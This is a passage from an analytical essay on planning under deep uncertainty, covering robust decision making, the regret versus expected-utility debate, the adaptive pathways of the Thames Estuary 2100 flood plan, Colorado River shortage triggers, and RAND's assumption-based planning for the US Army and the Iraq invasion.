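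They addressed this by showing their panel of RAND experts the case for Safety Valve and challenging them to think of surprises that would defeat it. The experts suggested a technological leap that doubled the decoupling rate from 2030, an epidemic that doubled death rates for twenty years, and a generation that lived in virtual worlds and no longer cared about anything familiar to us. The analysts added all three to the model. Safety Valve held up fairly well, though the technological leap lowered the odds needed to justify abandoning it from nearly ten to one to about five to one. Lempert and colleagues concede that with more time, or a better process, the experts could probably have found a more damaging surprise.

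Mogensen and Thorstad consider the argument that a plan which copes with everything the planners thought of will also cope with what they missed, but they are not sure they endorse it. The argument is plausible for general-purpose protection such as savings or spare capacity, but less so for a plan that analysts have repeatedly revised to pass a particular set of tests, since each revision may fit the plan more closely to the dangers included in the model.

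Building a model that can represent many people's views is slow, and researchers have begun to use language models for it. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) designed a four-step workflow in which ChatGPT 5.2 Instant turns an everyday description of a problem into the parts of a model, looks for other perspectives on the problem, combines the results, and writes a program that existing robust decision making software can run. People check and correct the output at each step. The researchers tried the workflow on two hypothetical problems, a town deciding how much pollution to release into a lake and a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. Both programs were acceptable after a few rounds of correction.

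The lake problem was the easier test, because it is a standard exercise with published code that may have been in the language model's training data. Pei and colleagues chose the electricity problem partly for this reason, since earlier studies had modelled it in different ways. Neither case shows whether a language model can suggest an important uncertainty that a group of specialists would miss, which would be the most valuable help. If it mainly repeats what people have written about a problem, it will tend to leave out the same uncertainties they did.

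Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, warned against going further and letting language models do the reasoning. He argued that organisations were adopting them for strategy and planning with little evidence that they were good at it, and that polished answers would make errors hard to notice. Language models have improved greatly since then, but part of his argument doesn't depend on how capable they are. The number of possible combinations multiplies with each new uncertainty, and no amount of skill can supply facts about the future that nobody has. Using a language model to draft the simulation model's code avoids much of this danger, because people can inspect the equations and change them.

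### Ranges that act as probabilities

Safety Valve succeeded in 98 percent of the sampled futures. This figure is a share of the sample, not a probability of success, and it depends on the ranges the analysts chose. If they had drawn more futures with high costs and doubled the number of failures to 102, it would have dropped to under 96 percent without any change in the world. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask whether robustness is attractive only because people implicitly read such shares as probabilities, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. They suggest that this objection may be answerable.

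One answer is to compare plans only by their largest regret, without counting futures. In the example with three plans, C's advantage then depends on including the first future, but not on how many others resemble it. If the analysts leave that future out as too far-fetched, plan B has no regret anywhere and wins easily. Leaving a future out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so the analysts still have to judge probability when they choose which futures to include. This method also gives a very unlikely future as much influence as any other, and Lempert and colleagues add that a participant can exploit this by exaggerating a favourite danger.

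It is better to treat the sample as a set of tests and add explicit probabilities at the end. The ten-to-one ratio for Safety Valve depends on the sample. If 102 of the 2,278 futures were failures, the ratio would fall to about five to one. But the combined probability at which the planner should switch would still be about 19 percent, as long as the plans' average regrets within the two groups stayed the same, so analysts should report the combined figure. They can also repeat the calculation with several probability distributions to see whether the choice changes, as Lempert and colleagues recommend when planners use probabilities at all.

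### The dispute with expected utility

Many economists and philosophers would say that decision theory already deals with uncertainty. A rational planner assigns each future a probability, even a rough one, multiplies it by the value of a plan's outcome in that future, adds up the results, and chooses the plan with the highest total. They would see robust decision making as, at best, a way to prepare this calculation.

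The arithmetic largely supports them. A plan's expected regret is the expected result of having the best plan in every future, minus the plan's own expected result. The first term is the same for every plan, so ranking plans by expected regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected performance. The 65 percent threshold between plans A and C is therefore an ordinary expected-value result. Lempert and colleagues accept this, calling their approach "consistent with Bayesian theory but inverting Bayesian practice".

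Under the standard theory, planners can also give extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes by valuing each additional point less than the one before. If they value an outcome at the square root of its score, for example, plan A beats C only when the first future's probability exceeds about 76 percent, instead of 65.

The real disagreement is over whether to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, whatever the probabilities. If the first future has a 90 percent chance, plan A yields 91.5 on average and plan C only 77.25. A planner who has good evidence for the 90 percent and still picks C gives up over 14 points on average for robustness. C has the higher average only if the first future is less than 65 percent likely, so even a planner who refuses to name a probability takes a position on it by choosing C over A.

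Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, argue that planners who try to maximise utility when the probabilities are unknown may be deceiving themselves. They propose *robust satisficing*, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and choosing the plan that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robustness and "good enough" are separate ideas, because a planner could also seek the most robust plan without setting a threshold. They defend the threshold by comparing it with approval voting, in which voters may support every candidate they find acceptable.

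The plans in the example can be compared by voting, with the futures as voters. If each future counts as a vote only for the plan that does best in it, B wins with two votes, A gets one and C none. If it counts as a vote for every plan that yields at least 35, C gets three votes, B two and A one. The second method reflects C's appeal, which is that it does well enough in all three futures, but the result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 85, C gets no votes. Both methods also weight the futures equally, which brings back the hidden probabilities.

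*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* offers a more modest defence of the method. It argues that methods for deep uncertainty are heuristics, rules that give good decisions for a reasonable effort, and that they suit institutions because institutions decide collectively. A single person may be able to assign a probability to every future, but a ministry, three companies and a campaign group will rarely agree on those probabilities. The paper observes that groups also find it hard to agree on what would be good enough, so robust satisficing does not entirely avoid the problem.

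This defence seems the soundest of the three. It lets planners use the probabilities for which they have good evidence, and it explains why they might put off arguing about the others until they know which ones matter.

### Experiments on scenarios and choices

Few experiments have tested whether the method leads people to choose differently. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a large and varied set of options. The tool showed scenarios to some participants and forecasts to others.

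In the fishery experiment, the two groups explored the set of options in much the same way, but those who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. Advocates of scenarios had led people to expect a somewhat different effect. According to Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a description of the project's grant, earlier work had suggested that scenarios help people restructure a decision by designing additional and more adaptive options.

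The experiment also can't show whether the scenario group chose better, only that the format makes people more cautious. People who look harder at the worst case will tend to move from a plan like A to a plan like C. That is an improvement if the first future has a 40 percent chance and a mistake if it has a 90 percent chance, and in a fishery with deep uncertainty nobody knows what the chance is.

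Earlier experiments provide little evidence on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) searched the literature and found only three, all with students as subjects. Schoemaker (1993) and Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) tested whether scenarios change people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third experiment, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios made people less susceptible to the way a problem was worded. Participants also reported making better decisions, but this was their own assessment.

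## Plans with built-in triggers: flood defence and water supply

Assumption-based planning gives an organisation signposts to watch and hedges that preserve its ability to respond. It does not specify what the organisation will do when a signpost appears, which Israel's leaders had to decide within hours in October 1973. From about 2000, researchers worked out how to write these decisions into the plan, each with a trigger agreed in advance. Flood and water agencies were among the first to try this.

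### Adaptive policies

*Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-Making* (Walker, Rahman and Cave, 2001) describes a policy that its makers expect to change, borrowing signposts and hedging from assumption-based planning. Suppose a town builds a reservoir large enough for the growth it expects. The water is certain to cover farmland, so the town compensates the farmers at the start. The population may also grow faster than expected, so the town hedges by buying land for a second reservoir. It then chooses a signpost, such as yearly demand, and sets a trigger, such as demand reaching 90 percent of supply.

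The town also prepares its responses, which can be of four kinds:

- A defensive action protects the policy without changing it. The town repairs leaking pipes so that one reservoir is still enough.
- A corrective action changes the policy. The town starts the second reservoir.
- A capitalising action exploits good luck. Demand falls, and the town sells the spare water.
- A reassessment starts the planning again because a basic assumption has failed, for example if the river that fills the reservoir is drying up.

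This framework adjusts one basic policy. It does little to help planners see how a choice made today, such as selling the land set aside for the second reservoir, may rule out an option they will want in 30 years.

### Tipping points and the map of routes

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) added a map of the possible sequences of measures. Each measure has a *tipping point*, the condition at which it stops meeting its goal. A dyke might protect a town until the sea has risen 50 centimetres. That figure depends on the dyke and the town's safety standard, so people who disagree about the climate can still accept it and disagree only about when the sea will reach that level. The dyke protects the town for 100 years if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, and for 50 years if it rises 10 millimetres a year.

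The map is drawn like a metro map, with each measure as a line that ends at its tipping point. Junctions show where planners can switch to another measure, and each route is a possible sequence of measures from the present to the end of the century. The map also shows which early measures lead to a dead end.

As with any hedge, planners find the decision date by counting back from the tipping point by the lead time of the next measure, say 20 years to replace the dyke. The trigger level is the tipping point minus the sea-level rise during that lead time. If the tipping point is a rise of 50 centimetres, the town must start when the sea has risen 40 centimetres at a rate of 5 millimetres a year, or 30 centimetres at 10 millimetres a year. A trigger that specifies only a level will therefore come too late if the rise speeds up.

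### A route through the Thames plan

The best-documented plan of this kind is for protecting London and the Thames estuary from the sea up to 2100. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began work on it in the early 2000s, and the government approved it in 2012. London already has the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich that closes when a storm or an unusually high tide threatens the city.

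Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, explain how the planners made their map. Reeder worked on the project at the agency. The team first asked how far extreme water levels could rise before each part of the defences failed, and then consulted climate projections. An improved Thames Barrier would cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres. At about 5 metres, protecting London in its current form would become difficult, and the city might have to give up some land.

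The team then assembled packages of measures to cover the plausible range. It first set the upper limit at 4.2 metres by 2100, but later research lowered this to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 90 centimetres. According to Reeder and Ranger, the new figures did not change the plan's near-term recommendations. This is good evidence that the early steps did not depend on a particular forecast, though an upward revision would have been a harder test.

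One route starts by raising the river walls, which extends the life of the existing barrier. The agency then improves the barrier by 2070. If extreme water levels rise 90 centimetres by 2100, they will still be far below the improved barrier's limit. If the rise is instead steady from 2000 and reaches 2.7 metres in 2100, it will pass the limit of 2.3 metres in about 2085. The German development agency GIZ (2024) puts the lead time for a major change to the Thames defences at 20 to 30 years. With a lead time of 30 years, work on the next barrier would have to start in about 2055, before the improved one was due to open. In that future London should skip the improvement and build a larger structure straight away, so the planners need to know which future they are in before they commit to a route.

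The Environment Agency has tried to keep the choice open. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, including an improved barrier, flood storage on marshes, and new barriers at two sites downstream. Until the agency picks one, it needs rights to the land for all of them, in an estuary where land is in great demand. It has marked out search areas of 4 and 7 square kilometres for a new barrier. This hedge costs little compared with a barrier, but it restricts what landowners can do for decades, for a barrier that may never be built.

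In *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*, Hall, Harvey and Manning continue the map past 2100 to 2300 and find two further thresholds. At the first, London needs pumps beside a movable barrier to drain the Thames. At the second, the only workable defence is a permanently closed barrier, with pumps lifting the whole flow of the river over it.

### Fifty closures a year

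The signpost with the clearest trigger is how often the barrier closes. Each closure interrupts shipping and leaves less time for maintenance, so too many would make the gates unreliable. The agency has set the limit at an average of 50 a year. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides, so the plan raises those walls before closures reach the limit.

The number of closures also depends on things the agency controls. It sometimes shuts the barrier against the tide to make room for floodwater coming down the river, which protects parts of west London. The plan phases out these closures by 2035. This is a shaping action in assumption-based planning because it helps the barrier last as long as planned, but some people in west London will face a higher risk of flooding. Better forecasts would also reduce the number of closures made as a precaution. The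 plan assumes that by 2040 every forecast of high tide will be accurate to within 20 centimetres. If forecasts are less accurate, the agency may have to raise the walls sooner.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, describes ten indicators, including Thames Barrier closures, sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, and the number of people living behind them. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten. It keeps the required height of each defence fixed and changes only the deadline for reaching it, so engineers can design a wall without waiting for a better climate forecast.

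### What the reviews changed

The Environment Agency completed its first review in 2016 and changed none of the dates. The sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan projected. The agency was not monitoring everything on its list, because it had no data on waves and could not measure how much intertidal habitat the estuary had lost.

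The ten-year review led to larger changes, which the agency adopted in 2023. The table takes its dates from that review, the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and the current plan.

| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| First raising of walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
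| Choice of a long-term option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Long-term option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of walls upstream | 2100 | 2090 |

Monitoring and review therefore changed the plan, although no measured trigger had been reached. The review found no statistically significant increase in closures. According to the review, the upstream walls might be needed sooner because the Environment Agency had switched to a higher projection of sea-level rise and had recalculated the present height of ordinary high tides, which was higher than the plan assumed. The agency brought forward the choice of a barrier to allow enough time for planning and approval. In a press release, it attributed the earlier milestones to accelerating sea-level rise, which leaves out much of the explanation.

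The review of costs also brought back flood storage as an option. Reeder and Ranger had reported that detailed modelling led the planners to reject it, but by 2023 the options' costs and benefits had become so similar that the agency reopened the choice among them. Returning to flood storage would have been harder if the agency had given up its interest in the marshes.

The barrier's replacement date came into doubt in August 2026, when the Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than expected. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035, and a new barrier could take 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. Publicly, the agency said only that it was assessing options, including upgrading or replacing the barrier.

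If those figures are right, the decision is needed much earlier than the agency's timetable shows. With a lead time of 30 years, a barrier needed between 2050 and 2060 requires a decision between 2020 and 2030. Even with a lead time of 20 years, the decision falls between 2030 and 2040, so the current deadline of 2040 works only if the barrier isn't needed until 2060 and the lead time is no longer than 20 years. The deadline for the upstream walls is also too late. The walls are supposed to hold down the number of closures, but their deadline is 15 years after closures would reach the limit.

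Hannah Cloke, a hydrologist quoted in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, had already argued for a decision before 2040. She pointed out that London got its first barrier 31 years after the 1953 North Sea flood showed the need for one. Construction took only the last ten of those years. Most of the time went on deciding what to build and where, which an agency can shorten by starting early.

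### How natural variability hides a trend

The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, more than twice as often as in any earlier year. London's mayor, Boris Johnson, was among those who wondered whether the city's flood plans were still adequate, according to Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans*. The agency kept to its plan. Record rainfall had swollen the river that winter. The limit applies to the ten-year average of closures, which was at most 14 because no other year in that decade had more than ten.

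This was a reasonable reading of the trigger, but averaging delays the warning. Only three years between 1982 and 2020 had more than ten barrier closures, and those years had 24, 20 and 50. With a record this uneven, closures could increase for a long time before a statistical test confirmed the trend.

Sea level is steadier but has the same difficulty. Suppose each year's average differs from the long-term trend by a typical 30 millimetres, because of winds and tides, and that the years are independent. The uncertainty in the estimated trend then shrinks quickly as the record lengthens:

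| Period | Estimated rise per year | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2014 | 4.5 mm | 1.2 to 7.8 mm |
| 1990–2018 | 3.6 mm | 2.3 to 4.9 mm |

The rates are the agency's for Southend, and the ranges follow from the assumed 30 millimetres. From 1911 to 2018 the sea there rose about 1.4 millimetres a year. Of the two records, only the 29-year one can rule out that this old rate had continued. The estimate fell from 4.5 to 3.6 millimetres a year between the two reviews, which someone might mistake for a slowdown.

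The Netherlands has a stronger reason than most countries to detect such changes early. Its Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, uses adaptive pathways and reviews its strategies every six years. In *The acceleration of sea-level rise along the coast of the Netherlands started in the 1960s*, Keizer, Le Bars and colleagues (2023) studied more than a century of records from six Dutch tide gauges. Wind and a tidal cycle of nearly 19 years had masked the acceleration. After correcting for both, they found that the rise had sped up from about 1.5 millimetres a year in the 1940s and 1950s to 2.9 in the first two decades of this century. Even with some of the best sea-level records in the world, researchers clearly detected the change only about 60 years after it began, twice the longest lead time for a Thames barrier.

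Rare events make even worse signposts. The Thames defences protect central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year. If that chance doubled, the probability of at least one such tide in the next 50 years would rise only from about 5 percent to about 10 percent, so planners would probably see none in either case.

Planners can get earlier warning by watching more common events, such as moderately high tides, or causes, such as the loss of ice from Antarctica. They then need a model to connect the signpost to the danger. The Thames planners relied on one when they changed their dates in response to a new projection, and given the Dutch record, they were right not to wait for barrier closures to confirm it. But a projection can change again, and a landowner who has to pay for a higher wall may find it easier to dispute than tide gauge readings.

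### Triggers in a computer model

Robust decision making can test an adaptive plan before anyone adopts it, by including the plan's triggers in the simulation. Lempert and Groves (2010), in *Identifying and evaluating robust, adaptive policy responses to climate change*, did this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The agency's plan relied on using more groundwater and recycled water. It became very expensive in simulations that combined a sharp drop in rainfall, larger cuts to imported supplies from climate change than expected, and less rain soaking into the ground.

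The analysts then let the simulated agency monitor its supply and demand, and invest in efficiency and in capturing storm water whenever it foresaw a shortage. This alone eliminated 72 percent of the high-cost outcomes. Expanding groundwater storage and recycling early as well raised the figure to more than 80 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from being willing to revise the plan, which costs little until a trigger is reached. The result is probably too favourable, because the simulated agency always acts on its warnings, whereas the military staffs in the experiments described earlier often did not.

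RAND also held a series of workshops where it presented its work to the agency's managers and other local decision-makers, compared several ways of describing climate uncertainty, and surveyed participants' reactions. Such surveys can show whether people understood an analysis and thought it useful, but they are poor evidence of the quality of the decisions, which in water supply may take 20 years to become clear.

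### Agreed cuts on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs its main dams, published the *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* in 2012. With RAND's help, it tested the system in more than 20,000 simulated futures up to 2060. Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, tended to fall dangerously low when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.)

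The study had identified the right danger. Since 2000 the river's flow has averaged between 12 and 13 million acre-feet a year, and in 2021 the government declared the river's first official shortage. But the study did not commit anyone to act. The triggers that took effect came from agreements the states had negotiated in 2007 and 2019, which set how much water each would give up when Lake Mead fell to particular levels. Under these rules Arizona lost 512,000 acre-feet in 2022, about 18 percent of its yearly share.

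This is the clearest case here of a trigger changing what people did. The states had already agreed how much water Arizona would give up once Lake Mead fell to a set level, so they did not have to negotiate that cut when the shortage came. However, the agreed cuts were too small. In June 2022, with the reservoirs still falling, the Bureau of Reclamation asked the states to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet in the following year. The states had no formula for sharing cuts of that size. Arizona, California and Nevada did not propose a plan until May 2023, after an unusually wet winter had eased the emergency. They offered to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, most of it in return for federal money.

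### Conditions that favour triggers

Evaluations of adaptive plans are scarce. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018), some of whom worked on the Delta Programme and the Thames plan, cite an earlier finding that researchers had done very little to evaluate how useful pathways are to their users. No one can compare London with a similar city that planned differently, and its defences have not yet faced the water levels the plan prepares for.

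These planners also had unusual advantages. The sea rises by millimetres a year, and the gauge at Southend has recorded it since 1911. The goal hardly changes, since Londoners will need protection from floods in 2070 as much as they do now. Engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate the level at which a wall will fail. Even so, the Thames planners revised one deadline by 15 years within about a decade, and may have to revise another by as much as 20. Where change is faster and records are shorter, planners should expect larger errors and less time to correct them.

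Triggers are easier to carry out when a single authority is responsible, but even the Environment Agency has only partial control over the estuary's defences. It maintains 12 percent of the fixed defences, which make up 39 percent of their total length. An 1879 act lets it compel the other owners in London to maintain their walls, but it has no express power to do so further out. After consulting its partners, it raised the time it allows for planning the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. No one could impose a solution on the seven states that share the Colorado, so the triggers there worked only to the extent that the states had agreed on the cuts beforehand.

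## How the methods have fared in defence planning

Defence planners seldom have anything like the tide gauge that flood planners can use to check their assumptions. The war they prepare for may never come, and if it does, nobody can know how it would have gone under a different plan.

### What would count as proof

Dewar and colleagues admitted in 1993 that nothing done in the short term can "prove" a planning method, and that even following a single plan for years would not prove it unless a competing plan ran in parallel. They proposed judging a method by whether planners find it useful, and by that standard they called assumption-based planning a success. Army planners working on doctrine and personnel had used it, those working on equipment and intelligence were studying it, and the Army was considering it for a new version of its long-range planning system.

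This is weak evidence, because planners may like a method that gives them a clear agenda, or an outside opinion to show their superiors, whether or not it improves the plan. RAND was also counting its own clients, and an office that disliked the method could stop using it.

The outcome of a single plan is also a poor test of the methods. If an assumption has a 20 percent chance of failing, a sensible hedge against that failure will go unused four times in five and look like a waste of money, while an organisation that ignored the danger will look shrewd just as often.

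An experiment would be more informative. Suppose an army gives the same plan to 40 staffs, trains half of them in assumption-based planning, and gives the other half equally long training in something else. Each staff then plays a war game in which an outsider has secretly chosen one of the plan's assumptions to break. If 14 of the 20 staffs trained in the method replan in time and 8 of the other 20 do, the difference is 30 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 59 points, so even an effect this large would be barely distinguishable from chance.

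Without such experiments, the evidence comes from individual cases, which can answer narrower questions, such as whether planners identified the assumptions that later failed and whether anyone changed a budget or a force as a result. Researchers can check the second in the organisation's financial plans, where Dewar and colleagues say prudent planners set aside money for hedges. If planners expect an assumption to fail in 2000 and need five years to prepare, they should have put money for the hedge in the 1995 column.

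### Force XXI and its missing actions

In 1995 Major General John Ellerson, the Army's director of strategy, plans and policy, asked RAND to test Force XXI, the Army's concept for operating in the early twenty-first century. RAND was to look for assumptions that could fail in the next 15 to 20 years. It carried out only the first two steps of assumption-based planning and left the other three to the Army's planners.

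Because Force XXI was still incomplete, Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) had to add a step they called rationalisation. The main document described the future world in one part and the Army's intended actions in another. The researchers rewrote it as a series of "therefore" statements linking beliefs about the future to actions. They could then check whether each assumption led to an action and whether each action followed from an assumption.

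If an assumption had no action attached to it, the concept's developers had more work to do. They had to decide how to respond to the assumption before anyone could tell whether it was load-bearing. For example, an army might expect more of its enemies to hide in cities but not have decided whether to fight there. The assumption will matter a great deal if the army builds a force for urban combat, and much less if it stays out of cities.

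Where actions had no stated assumptions behind them, the researchers worked out what the implicit assumptions might be and checked them with the concept's authors. They then sent the full list to planners across the Army, who judged how important and how vulnerable the assumptions were.

Force XXI's largest weakness was in "operations other than war", such as peacekeeping. The concept relied on giving well-trained, disciplined combat troops time and training to switch to these missions, though its own documents contained doubts that this would be enough. Dewar and colleagues judged the concept fairly robust apart from this problem and its unfinished parts.

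The diagnosis was sound but not new. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that the Army knew about the problem, and American troops had already served in Somalia and Haiti by then. The method helped by ranking the problem first and showing that no adequate action addressed it. The Army had one small hedge, the Peacekeeping Institute it founded in 1993. It planned to close the institute in 2003 and changed its mind only after invading Iraq.

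### The vocabulary spreads

By the time of the Force XXI study, assumption-based planning was central to a proposed redesign of the Army's long-range planning system. RAND later adapted the method to equipment purchases. In *A Methodology for Developing Army Acquisition Strategies for an Uncertain Future*, Peters used it to build a model for recommending how to divide investment among many kinds of capability.

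Other RAND researchers tested the Army's plans against imagined futures. In *Alternative Futures and Their Implications for Army Modernization*, Gordon and Nichiporuk (2003) considered worlds about 25 years ahead, ranging from a peaceful one to one full of failed states. They concluded that creating medium-weight forces, which are easier to move than tank divisions and better protected than light infantry, was a good long-range strategy. But the Army had announced its first medium-weight brigades in 1999, so the study supported an earlier decision.

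A good analysis of the future may also lead to nothing. Army After Next, an Army project of the 1990s, looked even further ahead than Force XXI. Two decades later, a veteran of the project wrote in War on the Rocks about still feeling guilty for failing to turn it into a workable concept. The writer concluded that success "is not measured by the elegance of ideas".

*Capabilities-based planning*, whose best-known theorist was Paul Davis of RAND, influenced the Pentagon's language more than any other idea. Planners using this approach design a force for a task, such as stopping an armoured invasion, rather than to defeat one named enemy. They vary the warning time, the help from allies, the terrain and the enemy's tactics, and compare how well different forces would do across all these cases. They then choose among the forces within a budget. Davis insisted on the budget because without one,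 planners could justify any purchase as preparation for some possible case.

The Pentagon adopted the term "capabilities-based" planning in its Quadrennial Defense Review of September 2001, a review of strategy and forces that Congress then required every four years. The review called for planning based more on how an enemy might fight than on who the enemy might be or where the war might take place. Yet it kept the Army at its existing ten active divisions. The following year the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, cancelled the Army's Crusader howitzer, which critics considered too heavy for the fast-moving forces he wanted. The cancellation changed the budget, but Rumsfeld had several reasons for it, and the new planning method may not have been decisive.

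The Project on Defense Alternatives had already complained that such methods protected existing budgets. It noted that the previous review, in 1997, proposed spending only 23 percent less than the average for 1976 to 1990, although the Soviet Union no longer existed. Spending levels alone can't show whether this criticism is right, since a government could have good reasons to keep a large force. But a method meant to reveal wrong assumptions should sometimes lead planners to give something up.

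American joint doctrine, which applies to all the armed services, lets planners assume something they cannot prove if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. If a key assumption might prove false, they should prepare a *branch*, an option for changing the plan while it is under way, or a *sequel*, a plan for the operation that follows. The commander chooses a sequel based on how the current operation ends.

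These rules partly overlap with assumption-based planning, but they mainly concern assumptions that planners know they are making. RAND's method places more emphasis on finding unstated assumptions. Branches and sequels also need troops and money before anyone can carry them out.

### Army 21 after thirty years

In the early 1990s, the Army 21 analysts looked 25 to 30 years ahead, a period that has now passed. They developed four imagined worlds, each beginning with the failure of one assumption.

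The first assumption, that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability, largely held. In the imagined world, the United Nations took over that role. UN peacekeeping did grow to more than 100,000 troops and police in the mid-2010s, but the UN never took over the American role, and vetoes in the Security Council often prevented it from acting. The US Army fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and it never needed the three-part force that the workshop had designed for the imagined world.

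The second assumption, that the United States would have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility, failed in part. A 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union barred the United States from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. China had not signed the treaty and built a large force of these missiles. The United States could still launch long-range missiles from ships and aircraft, but the Army had nothing comparable. In 2017 the Army made long-range weapons its top modernisation priority. The United States left the treaty in 2019, and the Army sent a new medium-range launcher to the Philippines in 2024.

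The participants in the Army 21 survey were right to worry about a rival, but their question about a competing superpower gave Russia, "rearmed Japan" and "emergent Brazil" as examples and did not mention China. A hedge against losing parity would still have been useful, whoever the rival was. RAND's *Alternative Futures and Army Force Planning* (Nichiporuk, 2005) included "major competitor rising" among six possible worlds for 2025, but classed it as a medium-good case, better than a world of terrorist networks or of widespread anarchy.

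The third assumption was that AirLand Battle-Future, the Army's draft concept for fighting conventional wars, would cover most of its operations. This assumption failed soonest and most completely. For most of the next thirty years, the Army's main work was peacekeeping in the Balkans and fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. The analysts had imagined the assumption failing because of more missions at home and environmental disasters that required American intervention. The Army did take on more domestic work, including hurricane relief, border duty and help during the Covid-19 pandemic, but this was not what made the concept inadequate.

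The fourth assumption, that American long-range weapons would remain effective, held for almost the whole period. But soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming of satellite navigation greatly reduced the accuracy of some American guided shells and rockets. Workshop participants had imagined something close to this, the spread of technology that defeats precision guidance. The Pentagon had a relevant shaping action under way, since it had launched the first satellites with a more jam-resistant military signal in 2005, but it was slow to put compatible receivers into its weapons.

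The war in Ukraine also casts doubt on the workshop's best signpost, a foreign demonstration of such technology. That signpost depended on the assumption that the interval between demonstration and fielding is predictable. Both sides have repeatedly changed their drones, software and jamming equipment within months, so the assumption no longer holds for this kind of equipment.

Of the four assumptions, one clearly failed, two failed in part and one largely held. This is a respectable result for a 30-year horizon, but it does not measure the analysts' skill, because the Army 21 list contained 23 assumptions and no one can judge how well the analysts chose without checking the other 19. At least one of those now looks doubtful. The Army had assumed that battlefields would be nonlinear, with opposing forces intermingled, but much of the war in Ukraine has taken place along a long, slow-moving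 front.

The Army's eventual responses to these failures had more immediate causes than Army 21. The Army gave priority to long-range missiles after China and Russia had built theirs, and it published a new counterinsurgency manual in December 2006, more than three years into the war in Iraq. Dewar credits the method with a change in Army doctrine, but the 1993 report names no funded hedges from the workshop. It could hardly have done so, because it appeared only a year after the Army 21 study, and Dewar and Levin carried out only part of the method in that study.

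### The plan for Iraq after Saddam Hussein

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and defeated its army in about three weeks. Looters then wrecked much of the infrastructure that the invaders had taken care not to damage, and an insurgency followed. *After Saddam* (Bensahel, Oliker and colleagues, 2008), a study that RAND researchers finished for the US Army in 2004, examines what went wrong.

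Military planning began in November 2001, when Rumsfeld told Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, to prepare a plan for removing Saddam Hussein. Its commander, General Tommy Franks, divided the war into four phases, the last of which would begin after the main fighting. Franks later wrote that he had told President George W. Bush this phase would take years, not months. But the command's declassified briefing slides from 2002, which Battle and Blanton (2007) published in *TOP SECRET POLO STEP*, describe the length of the last phase as "unknown" in some places and as "months" in others. The slides are better evidence of what planners thought at the time than a memoir written after the invasion.

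One of the slides, from August 2002, is headed "Key Planning Assumptions". It lists a credible provisional Iraqi government in place before the invasion, and Iraqi troops who would stay in their garrisons and not fight. Another shows only 5,000 American troops left in Iraq by December 2006. The number that month was about 140,000, according to Salon (2007), and in January 2007 Bush announced that 21,500 more would go.

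Central Command had therefore written down some of its load-bearing assumptions seven months before the invasion. The table lists four that mattered for security, with the doubts RAND found on record.

| Assumption | Doubts before the invasion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping order would take fewer troops than winning the war | The Army's chief of staff, Franks's predecessor and some reconstruction officials thought it would take more | The coalition had too few troops to stop the looting or close the borders |
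| Iraq would be stable after the fighting | Ground-force planners warned of crime, foreign terrorists and action by members of the old regime | An insurgency began within weeks |
| Iraqi police would keep order | Nobody planned for their absence | The police disappeared |
| Iraqi army units would surrender intact and help with security | Military planners in the region broadly accepted this | Most units dispersed |

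The assumptions were therefore partly ignored and partly unknown. Several people foresaw disorder and a shortage of troops, but even the planners who worried most about disorder expected to have a working Iraqi police force to deal with it.

### Warnings that reached the commanders

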